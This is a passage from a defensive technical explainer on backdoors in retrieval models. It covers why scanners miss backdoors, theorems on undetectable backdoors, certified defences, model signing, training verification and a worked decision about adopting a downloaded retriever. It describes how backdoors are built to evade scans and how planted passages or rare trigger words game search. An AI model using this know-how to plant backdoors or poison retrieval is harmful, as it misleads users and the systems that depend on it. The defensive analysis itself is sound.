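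Results should include the worst-case catch rate beside the average. On RoBERTa-Large, the weight classifier caught an average of 63% of backdoors over the three training strengths, but 0% at worst. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a pass lowers a 1% risk of a backdoor to 0.39% at the average catch rate and raises it slightly at the worst. The average depends on how many backdoors of each kind the testers included, and an attacker can use only the kind that the scanner misses.

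Estimating a scanner's worst-case catch rate requires many models, because the rate must be estimated separately for each kind of backdoor. DECREE flagged none of the ten DRUPE encoders, but with so few models, its true catch rate for this kind of backdoor could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A scanner would have to catch 59 out of 59 backdoored models to show, with the same confidence, that it catches at least 95% of one kind.

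## What can be proved about detection and removal

A proof, unlike a published catch rate, could cover every backdoor of a stated type, including ones nobody has built yet. Some proofs show that no practical test can find certain backdoors, while others guarantee detection or removal under stated conditions. Nearly all of these proofs are about models much simpler than a retriever.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

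*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor. A tester must tell whether a model came from an honest training procedure or an attacker's version of it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. Any efficient scanner then flags backdoored models at almost the same rate as honest ones, so passing a scan barely changes the probability that a model has a backdoor.

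The definition has a weaker version, in which the tester can only run queries and look at the outputs, and a stronger version, in which the tester also has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the second guarantee is strictly stronger, since someone who has the weights can also run queries.

The team proved the weaker guarantee for any classifier, using digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker builds a signature checker into the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The classifier answers normally on almost every input because the signature is almost always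 invalid.

Finding any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a digital signature. This is true even for someone who has the weights, though that person might notice the signature checker, which is not hidden. Any network can also be rewritten so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient is zero for every loss. Ordinary fine-tuning would then leave the backdoor intact, although a model that never learns would probably make its user suspicious.

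A signature is an awkward trigger for a retriever. Signatures are commonly 512 bits long, and a token from a vocabulary of 30,000 carries about 15 bits, so the trigger would be about 35 random-looking tokens. An attacker who writes the query could use it, but ordinary users would never type it.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved the stronger guarantee only for networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In their main example, the classifier is:

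$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws each gᵢ so that its inner product with a secret vector is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Telling these gᵢ from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The team proved a similar result for a one-layer network with a different activation function, under another hardness assumption.

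This backdoor gives the attacker less power than it seems to, because someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026).

### How far these theorems reach

Bogdanov's team proved that some deep networks can carry backdoors that no tester can detect, even with unlimited computing power. The first layer of such a network multiplies the input by a random matrix A, which reduces n numbers to m and stays fixed during training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances. The attacker picks a secret vector z of 1s and −1s and draws A so that Az is almost zero. An input x and its shifted copy x + z then get nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs match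 nearly as closely.

The theorem limits any test's advantage over guessing to roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where the encoder's first layer reduces n numbers to m. The team tried the backdoor on an encoder for small pictures of clothing, whose first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256. That makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little at that size, and the team did not determine the exact limit.

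This is the closest of the theorems to retrieval, because it concerns two inputs that should have different embeddings but don't. If one encoder handled both queries and passages, a passage equal to a query plus z would match that query almost perfectly. However, the theorem does not apply to a retriever like DPR. A text encoder begins by looking up a learned vector for each token, so adding 1 or −1 to every entry of an input has no counterpart in text. Ordinary training also changes the first layer.

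*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to plant backdoors in networks trained by any method. The backdoors are undetectable only if honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for real networks. Public hubs distribute ordinary weights, so an obfuscated retriever would stand out. The version for language models also needs a way to hide information in natural-looking text.

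*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* identifies a more general limit of the proofs for random networks. They compare the attacker's weights with a known random distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a trained model. The paper builds on the same ideas to attack pre-trained image classifiers, under different assumptions.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can distinguish clean from backdoored models for every kind of model, but a good test for ordinary dense retrievers could still exist. Nobody appears to have proved that backdoors in such retrievers are undetectable, or that some test would always find them. The failures of present scanners don't rule out a better one. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that flagged every backdoored model in its experiments, though the test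 needed a correction after it wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a lower learning rate. Developers could also use only kinds of model that are easy to check.

### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender a narrower task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger when the model receives it. They set this up as a game:

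1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f, from a known class, that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give the trigger the opposite label and differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

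The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, leaving the defender no way to tell them apart.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension, but cannot if ε is larger than that. To win, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from the sample, and uses it to predict the given input's label. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the suspect function's label, the input is probably a trigger.

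The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 then has at least an 80% chance of containing no changed input, and the defender's chance of losing is about 1.5% according to the proof. If ε is one in a thousand, keeping that 80% chance limits the sample to about 200 inputs, which is too few to learn from.

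A retriever probably falls outside this limit. BERT has about 110 million weights, and the VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow at least as fast as the number of weights. The guarantee would then hold only for a backdoor that affects far fewer than one query in 100 million, but a backdoor triggered by the word "author" would affect about one TriviaQA question in 125.

Efficient defence is harder still. Christiano's team proved that efficient defence is possible for any class that a program can learn efficiently, but impossible for the class of all circuits of moderate size, assuming that secure obfuscation and certain basic cryptographic tools exist. Decision trees, which reach a label through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a very fast defence when inputs are uniformly distributed. A backdoor that affects few inputs must involve an unusually long path through the original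 or the backdoored tree, so the defender only has to check the length of the path the given input takes.

Checking a neural network in the same way, by looking for unusual activity inside it, might miss a backdoor. The paper gives the example of a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so checking the gates one by one would reveal nothing unusual when the trigger arrives.

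The game can describe a retriever if f(q) is 1 when a particular passage ranks in the top k for query q. But the defender does not know which passage to choose, f changes whenever someone edits the collection, and the attacker picks the trigger deliberately. Even a defender who won would establish only that the current query is safe, and the model could still contain a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

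In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the defender removes backdoors without trying to detect them. The method relies on the correct answers following a simple pattern. The defender asks the suspect model about random inputs, where it is mostly right, and uses its answers to work out the answer to the real question.

If the correct answer is a linear function of the input, a defender can estimate it for a given input without running the model on that input. The defender picks a random line through the input and runs the model on two other points on the line. If the points are one and two steps away and the model returns 5 and 7, the answer at the original input should be 3. A false answer planted at that input has no effect because the defender never runs the model there. Repeating this with other lines and taking the median of the results protects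 against false answers elsewhere.

The guarantee holds for three families of functions:

- **Linear functions.** In the basic method, an answer accurate to within δ requires a model accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs, where n is the number of input dimensions. With 768 dimensions, an error of 0.1 would require a model accurate to about 0.0000065. A second method tolerates larger errors if the noise in the true labels is harmless.
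- **Polynomials.** The loss of accuracy grows rapidly with the polynomial's degree.
- **Functions with a few large Fourier coefficients.** These are functions of yes-or-no inputs that a few simple patterns describe well, including shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find the patterns, then measures their strength on trusted data. This produces a whole clean model rather than single answers.

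In each case the defender must know the distribution of inputs and assume that the true labels are close to a function in the family. The defender can test the model's average accuracy. Nobody knows the exact distribution of queries or a comparably simple rule for the relevance of a passage to a query, so the guarantee does not extend to retrieval.

Combining a model's answers to slightly altered versions of a query does not protect against backdoors in general. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that an attacker can corrupt the answers for all inputs close to a chosen one. The earlier undetectability paper proved a guarantee for this kind of smoothing, but only for triggers smaller than the added noise.

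### Certificates for detectors and rankers

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector for image classifiers that is guaranteed to catch certain backdoors. The detector takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise, and records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It then averages these shares over the images and uses the largest average as the model's score. In a clean model with four classes, noise rarely changes the prediction, so the score is near one quarter. If a small trigger works on every image, then every image lies close to the attacker's class, so noise moves images into that class more often and the score rises.

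The defender trains up to 100 clean models with the same architecture as the suspect one, using only a small set of clean images, then computes their scores and flags the suspect model if its score is unusually high by comparison. Detection is certain if:

$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-s) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big)$$

Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the images, σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the threshold derived from the clean models. π is the share of noisy triggered copies that the model still assigns to the attacker's class, taken for the image where this share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 1 and s is 0.5, the guarantee covers triggers up to size 2.05 when π is 98%, but only 0.84 when π is 80%. A pass therefore rules out small triggers that withstand noise, but not larger or more fragile ones.

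The table shows the share of planted backdoors that met this condition. The first row gives the best result across several noise levels for triggers no larger than 0.75.

| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faint patterns | 98% | 84% | 98% |
| Chessboard pattern | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 35% | 80% | 40% |
| BadNets patch | 15% | 65% | 25% |

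These results come from a version that discards the highest fifth of the clean models' scores as outliers. With many clean models, the proven limit on false alarms for that version is about 24%, rather than the nominal 5%. The proof assumes that the defender's models, which are trained on little data, tend to score higher than clean models trained on more. The measured false-alarm rate was zero for traffic signs and house numbers. For CIFAR-10, it was 6% in the test with random patterns and 25% in the other.

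CBD assumes a single trigger and a single target class. It gives no guarantee against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images, because noise disrupts WaNet's trigger. A retriever has no classes, and text does not allow small random changes. A defender could add noise to the token vectors inside the encoder, but replacing one word changes its vector to another word's, so few text triggers would count as small changes.

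Some newer guarantees limit only the false-alarm rate. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for agents that operate graphical interfaces, has such a guarantee, and the paper lists six older detectors published without one. These guarantees usually come from comparing each new input's score with scores from clean examples. With 99 clean scores, flagging an input only if its score is among the top five of all 100 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would also meet that limit, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many backdoors the detector misses.

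Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, came closer to search. They call a ranking certified if nobody can move a document from below the top K into it by changing up to R of the document's words. Their method hides most of the words at random, scores many such copies and averages the scores. If a document has T words and each copy shows k of them, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is:

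$$1 - \binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$

With scores between 0 and 1, changing words in a passage can raise its average score by at most the share of possible choices of visible words that include a changed word. For a passage of 58 words, with six visible and two changed, the limit is 0.20. The published theorem multiplies this limit by the probability of any single choice of visible words, which the average already includes. In this example, that makes the limit about 40 million times too small, so the paper's certified percentages do not follow from its argument. The certificate also covers only edits to documents already in the list, not triggers in the query or newly planted passages.

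### What a retriever's certificate would have to state

For a retriever, a useful certificate might take this form:

$$\text{for every trigger } t \text{ of at most } m \text{ tokens:}\quad \Pr_{q \sim Q}\big[\text{a passage from } P \text{ is in } \mathrm{Top}_k(q \oplus t,\, C)\big] \le \tau$$

Q is the distribution of ordinary queries, q ⊕ t is a query with the trigger inserted, C is the collection, and P is the set of passages the certificate covers. With m = 3, k = 5 and τ = 1%, the certificate would guarantee that no trigger of up to three tokens brings a passage from P into the top five results for more than 1% of queries.

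P is hard to choose. If it includes any text an attacker might write, clean retrievers fail too, since Zhong and colleagues' optimised passages misled a retriever that had no backdoor. If P contains only passages already in the collection, the certificate still holds when passages are added, because a new passage can only push old ones down the ranking. But the certificate does not cover the new passages, and deleting passages can move old ones up.

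Some triggers also have a legitimate effect. Adding "Pavia Cathedral" to a query ought to bring up a passage about Pavia Cathedral, and a certificate that forbids this would reject every good retriever. A usable certificate would have to exclude passages relevant to the trigger's own words, or compare the retriever's results with those of a trusted one. A limit on inserted tokens would not cover the grammar errors that Long and colleagues used as triggers, because these alter words already in the query.

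Even with these choices settled, testing every trigger is impractical. It takes about 300 searches without a hit to show with 95% confidence that one trigger works on less than 1% of queries. At a million searches per second, checking all 27 trillion three-token triggers would take more than 250 years, and checking all five-token triggers would take more than 200 billion years. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because even if a trillion randomly chosen triggers all proved harmless, as many as 80 of the 27 trillion could still work, and an attacker needs only one. An optimiser's failure to find a trigger is even weaker evidence, since it may have missed one that exists.

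A proof could instead cover many triggers at once. Bound propagation, a method for certifying networks, replaces an unknown token with a range of values wide enough to include every token, then computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer. These ranges tend to widen. If they doubled at each of 12 layers, the final range would be 4,096 times as wide as the first and would probably allow almost any ranking. Tighter methods may exist for smaller encoders or for networks designed for certification.

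The counting argument behind RobustMask suggests a more limited guarantee, which applies to each query and holds whatever the model's weights are. If a nine-word query includes a one-word trigger, and the system runs a search for every choice of three visible words, the trigger is visible in only 28 of the 84 searches. A planted passage that is retrieved only when the trigger is visible can therefore appear in at most a third of the result lists, and a rule that returns only passages found in more than half of them would exclude it.

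Nobody appears to have tested this on a backdoored retriever. Each query takes 84 searches, and three words often contain too little of the question to find the right passage. If either of two trigger words were enough to activate the backdoor, 49 of the 84 searches would include at least one, and the planted passage could be retrieved. Using only two words per search would restore the guarantee but leave even less of the question. If the trigger were grammar errors, they could be spread over most of the query, so almost every search would include one.

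## Deciding whether to use a downloaded retriever

No scan reliably finds a backdoor built to evade it, and no proof covers a full-size text encoder. A team choosing a retriever therefore needs evidence from outside the weights: who published the files, how the publisher trained the model, and who can add text to the collection the retriever will search.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes several attacker capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An attacker with model control can change a model's weights, and one with resource control can change the documents or web pages that a system reads while it runs. A backdoor that retrieves planted passages requires both. A team that downloads a model can seldom rule out model control, but it can often keep attackers out of the document collection. NIST calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers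 a critical open problem, and suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm their outputs can do.

### Signatures and file formats

A digital signature lets a user check that files come from the holder of a particular key and have not changed since they were signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains a specification for signing models published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher computes a hash of every file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and signs the list of hashes. The list can cover the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as well as the weights. The user recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

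The team still has to know whose signature to expect, because the specification accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac describes several Hugging Face accounts that offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name is not enough reason to trust a model. In its *Signature verification* instructions, IBM tells users to check for a specific IBM identity, though it still calls model signing experimental.

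Model signing is spreading but far from universal. By July 2026, NVIDIA was signing new models on its hub, and Kaggle was working with the signing project to sign models as users upload them. Version 1.1 of the signing software had been out since October 2025, and the developers were preparing version 1.2.

An attacker can also sign a backdoored model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes claims that a file is unaltered, claims about how it was produced, and claims about its properties, such as a benchmark score. A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has changed it, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

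A signature is most useful when the signer has a reputation to lose. It also helps if someone later finds a backdoor in a published retriever, because the team can tell whether it has the same files.

A model file saved in pickle, an older Python format, can run hidden code when a program loads it, while safetensors stores only numbers and descriptions of them. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a sensible policy. A hub may offer the same model in both formats, so the team should check which one its software loads. The team should also refuse to run extra code from the publisher, because that code could contain something like the trigger counter in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*.

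None of this protects against altered weights. A backdoored encoder fits in a safetensors file as easily as a clean one.

### Evidence about training

Publishers often name the base model and datasets they used. According to an Internet-Draft by Sharif, a proposal rather than a standard, two common formats for recording a model's lineage, CycloneDX and SPDX, don't verify it cryptographically. Unverified documentation is still useful because the team can use it to identify which official release to compare the model with and to repeat the training.

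Verification requires more from the publisher. In the scheme from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the trainer gives the verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A model briefly fits the data it has just seen better than other data, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data used just before it. The verifier can test for this pattern, which invented checkpoints lack. The verifier can also repeat some stretches of training and compare the resulting weights with the checkpoints.

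Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a language model with 124 million weights, about the size of BERT. The new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any stretches of training the verifier repeats. But the verifier cannot test whether the model fits data that the verifier has never seen. Repeating a stretch of training would expose such data if the verifier happened to choose the right stretch. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions of data and small changes to the weights.

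*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the first of these gaps. Liu and Sharma's software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step and replays a random sample of the steps. When it replayed 1% of steps, it almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Training took at most 19% longer in tests on several processors with models of up to 2 billion weights.

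The software is less likely to catch an attacker who cheats on fewer training steps. If it replays 1% of steps, an attacker who cheats on 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping every replay, while one who cheats on ten has about a 90% chance. A direct edit to the weights, like the one by Dai and colleagues, might need only one. Training a retriever is usually short compared with training a language model, so a verifier could replay a much larger share of the steps. Liu and Sharma's practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. The trainer also has to run the software during training, so it cannot certify a retriever that was trained without it.

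Zero-knowledge proofs could verify training without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that each update followed from data and weights the trainer had committed to in advance. But these proofs are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights, less than a tenth of BERT's size.

Even a perfect record shows only which data the trainer used. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the provider chooses or forges the dataset. The grammar-error attack by Long and colleagues would pass a check of the record, since the trainer could declare the poisoned pairs and each question in them has a correct passage.

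### Retraining from a trusted base

A team that doubts a retriever's weights can train its own retriever instead, using a language model from a signed official release and training pairs the team has vetted. Fine-tuning the suspect retriever is not an adequate substitute, and NIST warns that backdoors can persist through a user's fine-tuning.

Retraining removes whatever the retriever's publisher put in the weights, but the base model and the training pairs could still carry a backdoor. *SynGhost* put one in a pre-trained text encoder, so the base model should come from a publisher with a good record. Long and colleagues planted theirs entirely through the training pairs, so the team should prefer a smaller set of pairs from known sources to a large scraped one.

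Retraining mainly requires the team to collect the pairs and train the model, and the result may be less accurate. The team also has to encode the whole collection, but it would have to do that for any new retriever. Retraining makes most sense when the suspect model's advantage comes from a recipe or public data that the team can copy. If the advantage comes from a large private dataset, a retrained model will probably not match the suspect model.

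### Controlling the collection

If the backdoor depends on a planted passage, it does little harm until that passage is in the collection. Inspecting a random sample is a poor way to keep such passages out. The code-retriever attack by Li and colleagues used ten planted snippets in a collection of about 22,000. Someone who read 1,000 documents chosen at random would have a 37% chance of seeing any of the ten, and might not recognise it. Controlling who can add or edit documents works better, as does keeping a history of changes so the team can trace and remove everything from a bad source.

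A list of approved websites offers limited protection because a site's content can change after approval. NIST describes attackers buying expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of addresses and replacing the content. Recording a hash of each approved page would reveal the change, but a page that changes every day would need a new review each time.

Automatic filters help mainly against unnatural text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tests filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. For the retriever GTE Large, ordinary documents had a perplexity of 143, and passages optimised word by word against the retriever had 224 or 447. Fluent planted passages are enough for an attacker with a backdoor. These had a perplexity of 119 or 74, so a filter that removed improbable text would keep them.

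Paraphrasing each query before the search probably works better against grammar errors used as triggers than against ordinary trigger words, but it requires an extra language model run for each query. NIST notes that modifying inputs can be expensive and can harm performance. Paraphrasing also leaves the planted text in the search collection, as *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out, so a later query can still retrieve it.

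Controlling the collection does not stop a backdoor that promotes documents already in it. Xu, Hua and Xiao, for example, built a retriever with a backdoor that brings up a passage about Pavia Cathedral. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes BiasRAG, an attack that might work the same way. It ties triggers in the query encoder to demographic groups and related prejudices, and may not need an attacker to add biased text if the collection already contains some. In a company, a backdoor could promote an outdated safety procedure that nobody deleted.

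### Comparing two searches

A second search method can limit both planted and promoted passages if it doesn't share the backdoor. Keyword search has no trained weights that could contain a backdoor. A second dense retriever should have a different publisher, base model and training data.

A common way to combine two result lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage p by its rank in both:

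$$s(p) = \frac{1}{60+r_1(p)} + \frac{1}{60+r_2(p)}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the passage's ranks in the two lists, and a passage missing from a list gets no score from that list. If a backdoored retriever ranks a planted passage first and the other method doesn't return it, the planted passage scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A passage that ranks 61st in both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165, so the planted passage cannot reach the top five if at least five other passages are in the top 61 of both lists.

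This protection weakens quickly if the second method ranks the planted passage even moderately high. At rank 20 in the second list, the passage would score 0.0289, slightly more than a passage that ranks tenth in both. An attacker could achieve this in keyword search by putting a rare trigger word in the planted passage, because BM25 gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million passages, a word found in only ten has a weight of about 11.5, compared with 4.6 for a word found in 10,000.

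The formula also works poorly when the backdoor hides useful passages. If the second method ranks the right passage first but the backdoored retriever leaves it out, that passage also scores only 0.0164 and will usually be dropped. Taking the top few results from each list would keep it but would also let in planted passages. With three independent methods, the team could keep passages that at least two of them rank highly, which handles both hidden and planted passages as long as only one method has a backdoor.

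The measured results come from attacks that planted text for clean retrievers to find, so they test the second method more than they test a backdoor. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) optimised pairs of documents to rank highly for chosen queries in a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security. With vector search alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks, and at least one did in 36. Adding BM25 reduced the 19 to zero, but one document may still have reached the top five in some attacks, because an attack counted as successful only if both did.

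When Thornton optimised the documents for keywords as well, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded against the combined search. That test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 38% for vector search alone. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, both documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without BM25.

Keyword search is easy to manipulate when the attacker knows the query. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each of 623 science and medicine queries. Each document repeated the query and added an unrelated instruction. At least one reached the top ten for 88% to 100% of queries with BM25, a keyword method, and for 91% to 100% when BM25 was combined with an older vector method. A clean dense retriever did no better. For longer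 queries, documents containing only four randomly chosen query words reached the top ten of the combined search 89.5% of the time.

A passage planted for a backdoor usually has to be retrieved for many different queries, so it cannot repeat the words of each. Keyword search may therefore work better against a backdoor than these results suggest, though nobody appears to have measured this for a range of triggers.

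Combining search methods can lower accuracy. On the scientific queries, BM25 alone scored 0.662 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1. Combining it with the weaker vector method lowered the score to 0.465, so the second method needs to rank well on its own. Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that contained nearly all of a query's words. This stopped the documents that copied whole queries, but stricter versions of the rule could also remove many useful documents.

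Some systems add a reranker, a model that reads the query and each retrieved passage together and reorders the results. Dai and colleagues note that this may help if the team can trust the reranker, but a downloaded reranker carries the same risk as a downloaded retriever.

The two result lists can also serve as a test. Clean retrievers often disagree, so a single difference means little. It is more suspicious if one retriever repeatedly returns a passage for queries that share a word, while the others rank that passage far down. Suppose a trigger word occurs in 6% of 3,000 past queries and brings up one of ten planted passages half the time. Each passage would then appear about nine times, always with the same word. Thornton's best detection signal similarly compared how often a document appears for sensitive queries and for harmless ones.

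### A worked decision

In this invented example, a company is choosing between retriever A, from a little-known publisher, and retriever B, from an established laboratory. On 1,000 of the company's own questions, A puts a correct passage in the top five for 840 and B for 810. Only A succeeds on 70 questions, and only B on 40. The difference of 30 has a standard error of about 10, so A's real advantage is probably between one and five percentage points. If that range had included zero, the company could have chosen B without further analysis.

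The company then checks A.

| Check | Result for A | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, unfamiliar signer | The files are the ones the signer released | Whether the signer is honest |
| File format | Safetensors, standard code | Loading the weights runs no hidden program | Backdoors in the weights |
| Training record | Names a base model and public datasets, without proof | The company could repeat the training | Undeclared data and later edits |
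| Weight scan | No warning | An ordinary backdoor is less likely | Backdoors built to evade the scan |
| Comparison with B and BM25 on 3,000 past queries | No suspicious passages | A common trigger with passages already planted is unlikely | Rare triggers and passages added later |

The first collection holds 200,000 internal documents. The company calls it closed, but a review shows that it also takes in support emails and job applications, which outsiders write. The company moves these to a separate index that A does not search. An attacker would now need an insider to plant a passage in the first collection.

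A could still promote an old document or hide a useful one, so the company deletes superseded procedures and combines A's results with B's. It enforces access permissions outside the retriever, so a promoted document cannot reach someone who isn't allowed to read it. Running both retrievers means encoding each query twice and storing two indexes, but an index of 200,000 vectors of 768 numbers takes only about 0.6 gigabytes. With these restrictions, accepting A is reasonable if the combined search keeps enough of A's advantage. For questions where missing a document could lead to someone being injured, the company should use B or a retriever it trained itself.

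The second collection includes public web pages, so anyone can plant a passage. Sung and colleagues showed that even clean retrievers are vulnerable to planted passages, so B is at risk too, but an attacker would have to write text for each expected question. With a backdoor in A, a handful of passages could work for every query that contains the trigger, and planting more could raise the success rate, as it did for VenomRACG.

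The company can estimate how harmful a planted result must be to outweigh A's better accuracy. Suppose there is a 1% risk that A has a backdoor whose trigger occurs in 6% of queries and works half the time. If the backdoor exists, it affects 3% of queries. A's better accuracy also helps a net 3% of queries, and that benefit is nearly certain, while the backdoor has only a 1% chance of existing. A is therefore worth using only if a planted result does less than about 100 times as much harm as a missed answer. That may be true for a search page that people read with some care, but it is unlikely for a chatbot that can send emails or change records, because one planted instruction could do serious damage.

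A passed scan would do little to change this if the attacker had planned for the scan. For the web collection, the company should choose B and require a person's approval before the chatbot takes important actions. If it needs A's extra accuracy there, it can train the official base model using A's published recipe and vetted pairs, then compare the result with B on the same 1,000 questions.

Findings that would justify rejecting A for both collections include a failed signature, a need to run the publisher's own code, a scan warning, and a passage that keeps appearing for one group of queries without a good explanation. Rejecting A over a false alarm would still leave the company with B.

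The written finding should name the tests, the attacks they covered and the permitted use. For the internal collection, it might read:

> One embedding scan and a comparison with retriever B and BM25 on 3,000 past queries found no backdoor in retriever A. In trials on a similar retriever, the scan caught 35 of 40 ordinary word-triggered backdoors and 6 of 20 trained to evade it. The trials did not include triggers based on grammar or style. Retriever A is approved only for the internal collection, with its results combined with those of B. The tests should be repeated after any fine-tuning, and this approval should be reviewed before text from outside the company is added.

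Calling the model "clean" would leave all of this out, and another team could then reasonably connect the approved model to the web collection. The instruction to repeat the tests matters because fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor, as Shin and Park showed in image models.
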